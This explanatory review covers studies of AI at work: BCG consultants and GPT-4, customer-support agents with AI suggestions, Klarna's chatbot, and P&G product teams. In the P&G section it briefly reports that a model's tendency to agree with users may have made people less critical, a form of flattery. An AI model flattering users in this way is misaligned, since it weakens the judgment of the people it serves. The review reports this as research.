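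Coherence was not a very good guide to whether the advice was right, even among consultants who worked without AI. Their right answers scored only 0.6 points higher for coherence than their wrong ones, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.2. But a manager who receives a well-argued note usually assumes that its author has thought hard about the problem. Before AI, that assumption had some basis because writing such a note took effort, but consultants can now use GPT-4 to produce one without that effort. A BCG manager who reviewed these notes without solving the case herself would have been more impressed by the consultants who used GPT-4, even though they were wrong more often.

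The brand case also shows that a single piece of work can include tasks on both sides of the frontier. GPT-4 could help the consultants write a persuasive note about their choice of brand, but making the choice was outside the frontier. That choice required the consultants' judgment, and the better-written notes made it harder to see when that judgment was missing.

### What one failure can show

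The main limit of the brand arm is that it contains only one case, which the researchers built so that GPT-4 would fail. It is good evidence of what happens when consultants use AI on a problem that the AI gets wrong, but it doesn't show how often such problems come up. GPT-4 would have affected BCG's advice very differently if it had failed on one in a hundred of the firm's real cases than if it had failed on half of them.

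The Kleding case also tests only one kind of AI mistake, missing a clue in interview notes that contradicted an obvious reading of the figures. People might notice other mistakes more easily, such as a total that doesn't add up, or less easily, such as a plausible but invented statistic. The fall of 19 percentage points comes from this one case, so it isn't an estimate of the usual effect of an AI error.

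The experiment also provides less evidence about how people move around the frontier than its title suggests. Each consultant worked on only one side of it, so nobody had to decide, within one project, to use GPT-4 for the slogans but not for the choice of brand. The consultants who failed the brand case had not just seen GPT-4 do well on the shoe task, so the experiment did not test Dell'Acqua and colleagues' plausible argument that AI's excellence at neighbouring tasks makes its failures harder to anticipate. The two arms also differed in their time rules and in how graders scored them. The researchers did not mention a jagged frontier in their advance plan for the study and added that interpretation later.

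The paper uses "frontier" sometimes to mean the limit of what AI can do well, and sometimes the limit of what people do better with AI than without it. These limits don't always coincide. In Merali's experiment, people gained from weak models whose own answers were no better than unaided human work. A consultant could also, in principle, use a model that gets the brand case wrong and lose nothing, provided she spotted the error. About two-thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 did reach the right answer. The harm came from the model's mistake and the other consultants' failure to correct it.

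### Newer models and a moving frontier

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but no one appears to have published a test of a newer model on the Kleding case. The closest substitute is BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, many of which also ask for a recommendation based on mixed evidence. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave models the full text of each case and used another language model to mark the answers against a checklist drawn from the teacher's solution. Human annotators checked a sample of the marking. Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers, also helped to lead the BCG experiment.

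GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later version of the model that the consultants used, earned 63.9% of the available points. GPT-5.4, released about two years later, earned 87.2%. It improved on questions that call for subjective judgment as well as on calculation. But GPT-5.4 satisfied every item on the checklist for only 47.6% of the questions, up from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model from Anthropic that came out near the end of the study, did so for 50.9%.

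The gap between those two measures matters for a case like Kleding's. A model that analysed the spreadsheet perfectly and made sensible proposals but missed the interview clue would earn most of the points and still recommend the wrong brand. Many missing items are probably minor, though, so the share of complete answers makes the models look worse than they are. The test also doesn't penalise false statements outside the checklist, and it includes no human participants for comparison.

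Patel and colleagues tried to predict which questions would be hard for the models. The business discipline and the type of question, such as numerical or subjective, explained only about 5% of the differences in score. Nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. This is good evidence that the frontier is still jagged at a much higher level of ability. A rule such as "use it for marketing but not for finance" would do little to help a manager decide when to trust the model. One exception, which bears on the Kleding case, is that the models scored 85.9% on finance questions about real companies and 70.9% on those about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the real companies' figures were in the models' training data.

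AI agents, which work through files and software by themselves over many steps, have improved even faster. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues) tested eight agents on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best agent completed 24.0% of them on its first attempt. Mercor, the company that runs the test, has since revised it, and its *Best AI models for management consulting agents* lists an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that completes 80.0% of the consulting tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the January result also covers banking and law, but the gap is too large for that difference in tasks to explain most of it.

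These agents still make a mistake that resembles GPT-4's. In September, Mercor (2026) reported that a model would sometimes search through messy communications and find the information it needed, but on another attempt at the same task would not look. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four attempts at 56.3% of the tasks. These failures prevent a consultant from learning which tasks are safe to delegate, because the same task may be inside the frontier on one attempt and outside it on the next.

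Simple arithmetic shows how the consultant's contribution changes as models improve. Suppose that a consultant without AI is right in 84.5% of cases, as in the experiment. Suppose also that with AI she is right in 65% of the cases the AI gets wrong, roughly the experiment's figure, and in 95% of the cases the AI gets right, a figure invented for this example.

| Cases the AI gets wrong | AI alone | Consultant with AI | Gain over consultant alone | Gain over AI alone |
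|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 50 right | 80 right | −4.5 | +30 |
| 30 in 100 | 70 right | 86 right | +1.5 | +16 |
| 5 in 100 | 95 right | 93.5 right | +9 | −1.5 |

On these assumptions, the AI helps only if it fails fewer than 35 times in 100. If it fails half the time, the firm would do better without it. But as failures become rarer, the consultant contributes less, even though her ability to catch mistakes is the same in every row. In the last row, she corrects about three wrong answers and spoils nearly five right ones, so the firm would do slightly better to send the client the AI's answer without her changes.

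That ability could also decline as mistakes become rare, and people already miss many of them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant in the last row were right in only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, her total would fall from 93.5 to about 92, still well above the 84.5 she would get alone. Her firm's results would still improve, so it would have little reason to notice that she now missed most of the AI's errors.

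## Customer-support agents with AI suggestions

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed customer-support agents for months as they answered real customers with help from an AI tool. Noy and Zhang's participants and the BCG consultants, by comparison, spent at most a few hours on tasks set by researchers. With the tool, the support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less-skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

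*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but the tool dates from 2020. The first working paper put the average gain at 14%, a figure that many accounts still repeat. The results below come from the revised version.

### The tool and its rollout

The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a large company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. They answered technical questions by chat, often about payroll, taxes or account access. A session lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem.

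The tool ran on GPT-3, which predates the model behind the first ChatGPT. It monitored each conversation and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and customers saw only what agents chose to send. When the tool had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool during the study. Most of those users got it between autumn 2020 and the following winter. The rollout was slow because each agent first needed a three-hour online class from one of only two trainers, and because the company had paid for a limited number of users. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to different classes, to avoid disrupting service. About 5% of a typical team had the tool in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021.

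Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool helped agents resolve 0.30 more issues per hour, a gain of 15% over the earlier average of 1.97. They compared how much agents improved during the staggered rollout and adjusted for time in the job, since agents get better with practice. Comparing raw averages would have overstated the gain. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues per hour and agents who never received it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 per hour before the tool arrived.

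Managers decided who went to which class, so they may have favoured agents who were already improving. To check this, the researchers replaced each agent's starting date with the date the first person in the agent's team got the tool. The effect on speed hardly changed, and the gain in issues resolved rose to 0.55 per hour. The company had also run a pilot in August 2020 with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the tool. The gains were similar, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they had to compare the chosen agents with everyone else, which loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

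Neither check rules out that the first teams to get the tool were also changing in other ways. The 15% figure is also based on only a subset of agents, because some subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats ended in a solution. The study can show augmentation, meaning that agents do better with the AI than without it. It can't show synergy, which would require agents with the AI to outperform the AI alone, because the AI never answered a customer by itself.

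### More chats, but few extra solutions per chat

| | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.1 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. An agent who handles 2.4 chats an hour and resolves 82% of them resolves about 1.97 issues an hour, so nearly all of the gain came from completing more chats, partly by handling several at once. The tool did not make the average agent noticeably better at solving a given customer's problem.

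The tool helped less skilled and newer agents more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months. With the tool, the bottom fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, a gain of 36%. The top fifth resolved about as many as before. They handled slightly more chats but resolved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year's experience did not improve.

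Some of this could be regression to the mean, as in the comparison of stronger and weaker consultants at BCG. But in that case the top agents' output should have fallen after they got the tool, and instead raw output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds alike.

New agents resolved about 1.8 issues per hour at first. Those without the tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 after five months. On several measures, agents with two months' experience and the tool did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. These groups contain different people, but a third group received the tool only in their fifth month. They improved at the slower rate until then, and afterwards as fast as agents who had always had it.

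### How the tool passes on experts' methods

Good support agents know things that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to calm a customer and when to ask another question. The best ones ask more questions before offering a solution, so they waste less time on the wrong problem.

The tool's developers trained GPT-3 on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, including whether the agent had resolved the issue and how long it took. They gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. The model learned which replies tend to lead to a quick solution. When a similar problem came up in a new agent's chat, the tool suggested the kind of reply a strong agent would have sent.

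Suppose a bakery owner reports that the payroll page rejected her bank details. A new agent might tell her to type the number again. An experienced agent might first ask whether she has changed banks this month, because they have seen several customers whose old account was still attached to their payroll. If the training data contain enough of those conversations, the tool will suggest the question to the new agent, who only has to recognise it as sensible and send it.

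The judgment in that reply still comes from human experts, rather than from the agent in the chat. For a new agent, the tool substitutes for experience she does not yet have. The experts' judgment now helps far more customers than they could talk to themselves, but it gives them less of an advantage over their colleagues. Expertise can therefore become more valuable to the company even as it matters less whether an expert handles any particular chat.

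Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more, which supports this account. The average agent followed 38% of them. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became 10% more productive, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. But agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and those with the most to gain may have followed it most. The measure also counts a suggestion as followed if the agent typed something very similar herself, so it includes some replies she would have sent anyway.

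High-skill and low-skill agents also wrote more alike with the tool. On a scale of similarity in meaning from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the average score between their chats rose from 0.55 before the tool to 0.61 with it. That is a fairly large move, because a high-skill agent's own chats from before and after the tool scored only 0.67. The low-skill agents' writing changed more, as one would expect if they were learning, rather than if everyone were drifting towards the same stock phrases. Changes in what customers asked about could still account for part of the convergence, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

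The tool helped agents most with moderately rare problems, even though a language model usually does best on common ones, where it has the most examples.

| How common the problem was | Reduction in chat time |
|---|---|
| Payroll, taxes and account access (half of all chats) | about 10% |
| Moderately rare (75th to 90th percentile of rarity) | 14% |
| Rarest tenth | 11% |

Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so a perfect suggestion adds little. For the rarest problems, the tool had few examples to learn from and sometimes offered no suggestion. Problems in between were common enough across the company to train a model, but a particular agent might never have seen them. Among problems that were equally common across the company, the tool shortened chats by 15% on the topics an agent had handled least and by 10% on those she had handled most. The difference is modest and concerns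 only time, but it fits the idea that AI helps most when it supplies knowledge the person is least likely to have.

The tool improved agents' English. Their messages became easier to understand and closer to the way Americans write, especially among agents in the Philippines. Customers were more polite to agents who had the tool, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Better English is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because they depended on how familiar an agent was with a topic.

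### When the suggestions stopped

Agents may have finished chats faster because they had learned something, or only because they were passing on suggestions. The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and the two explanations predict different results during these outages. An outage often affected only some of the agents working at the time, for example because the others had logged in before the system crashed.

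Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected the developer's reports of the largest outages and compared how long chats lasted during them with how long they lasted before agents had the tool. One outage happened on September 10, 2020, when an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take. Among agents with the tool, the share of chats without suggestions rose that morning from the usual 30 to 40% to almost 100%.

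When the tool was working, chats were about 10 to 15% shorter than before it was introduced, and during outages they were 15 to 25% shorter. If agents had only been passing on suggestions, chats during outages should have returned to their old length.

The gain during outages also depended on how long agents had used the tool. Agents were not much faster than before if the outage came a month after they got it, but they were clearly faster after three months. Only agents who had followed many suggestions from the start improved during outages. Those who had mostly ignored the tool were no faster, even after months of access.

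The researchers think that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. Before the tool, training was a short weekly meeting in which a manager reviewed a few chats. Managers often told agents to be quicker without explaining how. The tool instead suggested a specific reply when the agent needed one.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. It would be odd if agents really worked faster without the tool than with it, and outages were rare enough that chance or a run of easier questions could explain the difference. The growth over time is better evidence. Three months of ordinary practice might also make people faster, but it should have helped the agents who ignored the tool too. However, more experienced agents followed fewer suggestions at first and had less left to learn, which weakens that comparison.

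A larger gap is that the researchers knew only how long each chat lasted during an outage, not whether the agent had solved the problem. The test therefore shows that agents kept some of the speed they had gained, but not whether they could have spotted a bad suggestion, which is a different skill. An outage of a few hours is also too short to show much about deskilling over years.

### What happens to the best agents

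Top agents had the least to learn from the tool, yet they took up its suggestions as quickly as everyone else. At first, agents with more than a year's experience were more sceptical and followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% among agents with less than three months' experience. Five months later the gap had closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the best agents sometimes accepted an adequate suggestion because it was quicker than writing a better reply.

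The immediate harm was small, but the developers kept training the model on top agents' conversations. If the best agents mostly send the model's suggestions, the new training data will contain more of those suggestions and fewer original solutions. That matters little for questions the model already handles well, but when a tax rule changes or a new fault appears, someone has to work out the answer before the model can learn it.

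There was no sign of such a decline during the study. Agents who joined later used a more recently updated version of the tool and gained about as much in their first month as earlier users. But the study was fairly short, and the company's products changed little, so it was not a hard test.

Pay makes the problem worse because agents earn bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20 to 40% of an agent's income. An agent who spends ten more minutes finding a new solution may lose part of her bonus, even though the solution could later help thousands of customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for what they contribute to training the AI. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. In that job, AI complements the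 expert's judgment because each correction can improve many later conversations.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba has since found losses among top agents too. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents on the shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half of them had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents with access identified problems 8% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points out of 5. Their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules determine which remedies an agent may offer, however well the agent's message is worded.

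Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 among the highest-rated fifth. The highest-rated agents' customers also came back slightly more often. The estimated rating changes look too large. The raw average for the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points, almost the same as the estimated effect, which would mean that similar agents without the tool hardly improved after their bad month. Some of the rise, and some of the top group's fall, may be ratings returning to normal after an unusually bad or good month.

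The experiment still suggests a different reason why good agents might do worse. The top fifth used suggestions in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, and showed no sign of accepting bad ones more readily. But with the tool, their customers waited about 9% longer for replies. The tool also appeared to make these agents spend more time in other open chats, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. If the effect is real, the tool harmed their attention more than their judgment. The same may have happened in the earlier study, where the top agents handled a few more chats per hour without finishing individual chats faster.

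### AI that answers customers alone

In both studies, an agent decided what the customer would read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours, a modest saving compared with removing the agent altogether. Many companies now let AI answer some customers without an agent.

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and problems took less than 2 minutes to resolve, down from 11.

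These figures imply that the questions were simple. Split among 700 agents, 2.3 million conversations a month is about 3,300 each, or roughly 20 an hour in a 160-hour month, compared with 2.4 an hour for the software company's agents. The chatbot's two-thirds of Klarna's chats may therefore have been much less than two-thirds of the work. Equal satisfaction is also hard to interpret if the chatbot kept the easy questions and passed the difficult ones to people. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, called it a filter in front of customer support. He found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly handed him over to a person.

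In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he blamed an excessive focus on cost for "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. The change was much smaller than the failure of automated support that many headlines described. The new hiring scheme began with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "still AI-first". The chatbot continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries, as Customer Experience Dive reported, and one aim of the scheme was to replace the thousands of agents Klarna employed through outside contractors. Siemiatkowski soon disputed the headlines, saying in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* that the company was giving AI more customer-service work.

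Later figures support his claim. By November 2025, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna reported in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that its workforce had fallen by 49% since late 2022, though this company-wide figure does not separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. In November 2026, Klarna began testing another assistant, which helps with returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

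Klarna mainly corrected the goal it had set for customer service. Managers had judged the service largely by its cost, and a chatbot can keep costs low while serving some customers badly. Recognising this required someone who could decide what the service was for. It did not require a person to check each answer, and Klarna did not return to that practice.

The bank Lunar reports an even higher share of automated support. Its chief technology officer told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that 80% of customer sessions end without a human agent and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating, a larger share than when people answered everything. But people were then answering the hard questions too, so the AI could score higher without answering any particular question better. Some sessions may also have ended without a human agent because the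 customer gave up. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning similar questions to AI alone, agents alone and agents with AI.

Some companies have hired people back after replacing them with AI. Bussewitz reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026) that this happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that nobody knows how common it is. Managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told the recruitment company Robert Half that they had refilled such jobs because the work needed human oversight, quality control or the ability to manage relationships. Robert Half makes its money from hiring, so its account may overstate the trend.

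In customer support, the work left to people is mostly questions that AI cannot resolve and customers a company wants to give special attention. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes Klarna's plan to use AI for easy questions and people for VIP service. When AI answers alone, no person checks its replies. Ivanova recalls that an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $880. In the software company's system, an agent who knew the policy could have deleted that reply before the customer saw it.

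This division of work could make judgment more valuable in the chats that remain, as in Gans's example of the lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. A customer who reaches a person at Klarna has probably already had the standard answer, so an agent who can only repeat it is of little use. But fewer people may do that work, and new agents will have fewer easy chats to learn from. They may also get less help from AI than new agents did in 2020, because the questions that reach them are the ones AI has already failed to resolve.

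## Product developers working alone, in pairs and with AI at Procter and Gamble

New support agents used AI to adopt the methods of better agents in the same job. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) that tested whether AI could also substitute for a colleague with different expertise. People who worked alone with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those of pairs who worked without it.

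The results below come from the version of the paper published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, which covers 791 professionals. The working paper by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) gives 776, the number who also completed every survey.

### One person with AI and two people without it

Between May and July 2024, P&G staff from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side of the business joined a one-day online workshop. They had been at the company for about 11 years on average. They worked on problems their own business units were trying to solve, such as how to persuade people who had never tried a type of product to use it regularly. Each individual or pair wrote a proposal of one or two pages, and the best would go to the heads of the business units.

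The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Every pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, and most partners did not know each other. The AI groups had an hour's training and used a tool built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July workshop. Business and engineering students and recent graduates then graded the proposals blind, from 1 to 10.

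| | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share in the top tenth of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations (6.3%) | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 (9.6%) | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 (10.2%) | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI scored slightly higher than pairs without it, but the difference is too small to establish which did better. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true difference could plausibly range from about 0.1 standard deviations in favour of the pairs to 0.35 in favour of the individuals. Even if the pairs did better by 0.1 standard deviations, one person with AI came close to matching two people without it.

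The researchers estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from doing what a colleague would have done. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations but that of pairs by only 0.15. The researchers treat the 0.15, about 40% of the individual gain, as help that is useful even to someone who has a colleague, and the rest as a substitute for the colleague. They call this estimate indicative, and it is statistically weak, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if AI helped individuals and pairs equally. Pairs may also have gained less because they had to agree on how to use the tool.

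Working with a colleague may still have helped produce the very best proposals. Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as unaided individuals to produce a proposal in the top tenth, while individuals with AI were hardly more likely than unaided individuals to do so. But these top proposals were few, about 19 from the pairs with AI and 12 from the individuals with AI, and the difference between those two groups is not quite statistically significant.

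### Whether AI replaced a colleague's expertise

The graders also scored how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. For example, if a dairy asked its staff how to sell more yoghurt, a food scientist might suggest a thicker recipe and a marketer might suggest smaller pots for lunchboxes. With AI, either might propose combining the two.

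Pairs without AI did not reliably balance technical and commercial ideas. The researchers describe these pairs' proposals as balanced, but their analysis found that the proposals clustered towards the technical or the commercial end, probably because one partner dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI clustered less.

The balance score describes a proposal's subject matter and doesn't measure whether its claims are correct, so a colleague from the other department might still reject a balanced proposal. AI raised the grades for novelty, impact and business potential, much as it did for overall quality, but the four groups did not differ significantly in feasibility. A marketer would most need a food scientist to judge feasibility, because the food scientist might know that a thicker recipe would clog the filling machines. The student graders wouldn't have known that either, so even the feasibility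 grades are a weak test of a colleague's knowledge.

The researchers also compared people who regularly develop new products with people who seldom do. With AI, the less experienced group working alone did about as well as pairs that included a regular product developer. The researchers conclude that AI can substitute for the guidance of an experienced colleague. But when people worked alone without AI, the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, so the experiment provides little evidence that AI made up for a lack of experience. AI also did not narrow a gap between the groups, since the regular developers gained at least as much from it as the others (0.43 standard deviations compared with 0.32).

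An experiment at IG, a British financial company, suggests a limit to this kind of substitution. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, had employees outline an article for the company's website and then write it. Some were web analysts, who regularly write such articles, and others were marketing or technology specialists. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, report that with AI all three groups produced equally good outlines. The marketing specialists also wrote articles as good as the web analysts', but the technology specialists did not.

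Interviews suggested that the technology specialists had made the AI's drafts worse by removing "marketing spin", cutting articles below the best length for search engines, and deleting the lines that invited readers to act. The marketing specialists knew enough about persuading customers to recognise the useful parts of a draft. A two-page product proposal is more like IG's outlines than its finished articles, so AI may replace much of a colleague's contribution to a proposal, but less of their contribution to turning it into a product.

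### Generating ideas and choosing among them

Each individual or pair at P&G wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into the full proposal, so the researchers could measure the quality of the ideas separately from the quality of the choice. The limit of five also removed one of AI's advantages, since a language model can produce dozens of ideas in a minute.

AI raised the average quality of the five ideas on each list. The gap between the best and worst ideas stayed about the same, so AI seems to have improved strong and weak ideas alike. This is fairly good evidence that AI contributed more than fluent prose. The final proposals were more than twice as long with AI. Their length might have impressed graders, although longer proposals did not get better grades among people without AI.

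The researchers measured selection by how often people chose the idea with the highest quality score. Pairs without AI did so about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would pick the top-scoring idea 20% of the time.

People with AI still chose better ideas on average because they had better lists to choose from. For example, a pair without AI might have ideas worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points and choose the best, while a person with AI might have ideas worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points and choose the second best. Both end up with a 7-point idea, because the better list makes up for the worse choice.

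The researchers conclude that human judgment is still valuable for selecting ideas, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that AI improved the ideas, mainly because no group left the choice to AI. The training materials included a prompt for having the AI rank the ideas and pick the best ten, but only 38% of participants used any of the suggested prompts. The researchers acknowledge that people with AI may not have used it to choose. The 37% could therefore reflect people's own choices among ideas that AI had helped to write, and it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would have chosen.

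Selection was also not one of the main questions in the researchers' advance plan, and they describe the pairs' advantage as small. They score choosing the second-best idea as low as choosing the worst. They also assume that the quality scores correctly identified the best idea, which is doubtful when two ideas are close.

The researchers suggest two reasons why AI might have made people choose less well. Its tendency to agree with users may have made them less critical, or people may understand an idea less well when they did not think of it themselves. Either would mean that AI weakened people's judgment. A good choice was still worth about as much with AI as without it, because the gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same. AI therefore did not complement judgment at this stage.

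### From a written proposal to a product

The exercise lasted one day and ended with a written proposal, which student graders might rate highly even if the product would fail with customers. Partners who barely knew each other had no time to build trust or to revise the idea after a failed prototype. Some of the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's development process, but the researchers could not observe what happened to them.

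The experiment had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether people working with AI did better than AI would have done alone. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so GPT-4 might have done about as well without them. But they may have contributed a great deal through their instructions, and some participants kept none of the AI's sentences.

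Proposals written with AI were more similar to one another in meaning than those written without it. This could matter more to P&G than to any one participant, because a company that develops several products wants its product ideas to differ. P&G gave money to Harvard Business School during the research, and the researcher Karim Lakhani had previously been a paid consultant to the company. The advance plan and blind grading leave less room for bias in the main results than in the later analysis of selection.

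GPT-4 is now an old model, and most of the participants had little experience with AI, so people might gain more today. But newer models may need less human help to write a good proposal.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people create advertisements for a think tank's report, working either with another person or with an AI agent that could write text and choose images in a shared workspace. People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 5 million times. Overall, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

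This is stronger evidence of market success than P&G's grades. But the participants were members of the public rather than advertising professionals, so the AI was not replacing an expert colleague.

### Whether models now choose well

Later studies find that AI models can select well from written descriptions, sometimes better than experienced people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) is the most direct test. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could look up the results. Each forecaster worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and how much they had raised so far.

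| | Pairs of projects in the right order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 67% |
| Combined judgments of 346 managers | 56% |
| Chance | 50% |

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a less accurate ranking than Gemini's alone.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and Gemini's lead over the best investor is only borderline statistically significant. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so luck probably contributed to its score. The managers were better at finding the biggest successes than at ordering the whole list. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about as well as many of the stronger models did. The summaries also gave everyone the same information, whereas a P&G developer might know that the company had already tried a similar product and why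 it failed.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) examined personal-care products, which are closer to P&G's business. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played consumers of particular ages and incomes and reacted to 57 product concepts. The models' average ratings matched those of real consumers about 90% as closely as two halves of the same consumer panel matched each other. When the researchers left out the personal details, the figure for Gemini fell to about 50%. The models could therefore help a company choose between concepts, but only if someone set up the test well. The study measured whether people said they would buy a product, not whether they bought it, and some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products.

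Newer models can match experts in judging research ideas too. In *InsightPro* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a sample of 72 ideas. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves, but matched them less closely on whether an idea was sound. Experts and a model can give similar scores and both be wrong, so testing a model against actual results is more informative. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a small model trained to predict which of two AI research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. It was right 77% of the time.

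Good recommendations from an AI can improve people's decisions, but adding explanations may not improve them further. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 early-stage innovations. Those who saw an AI's recommendations made better decisions than those who didn't. When the AI also gave written reasons, people followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better. There was some evidence that the reasons led them to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential, which are often the ones a company most wants to find.

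## Task-exposure studies and what happened in exposed jobs

The experiments described so far each cover a handful of tasks in one kind of job. To estimate how much of all work AI could affect, researchers have rated thousands of tasks from written descriptions. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. Other researchers use these ratings to sort occupations by exposure to AI and check whether employment or pay changed more in the more exposed ones.

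### How the ratings work

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. Quality counted as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped.

A task is directly exposed if a chat model such as ChatGPT could by itself halve the time the task takes. It is exposed with software if the model could not do this alone, but someone could build a program around it that would, such as one that consults a company's records or generates images. All other tasks count as not exposed. The ratings assume a model like GPT-3.5, the one Noy and Zhang tested.

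Suppose a dairy manager has 20 tasks. Three, such as drafting press releases, are directly exposed. Eight, such as answering complaints from the order records, are exposed only with software. The other nine, such as inspecting the filling line, are not exposed. The occupation then has three possible exposure scores, depending on how much the eight software-dependent tasks count.

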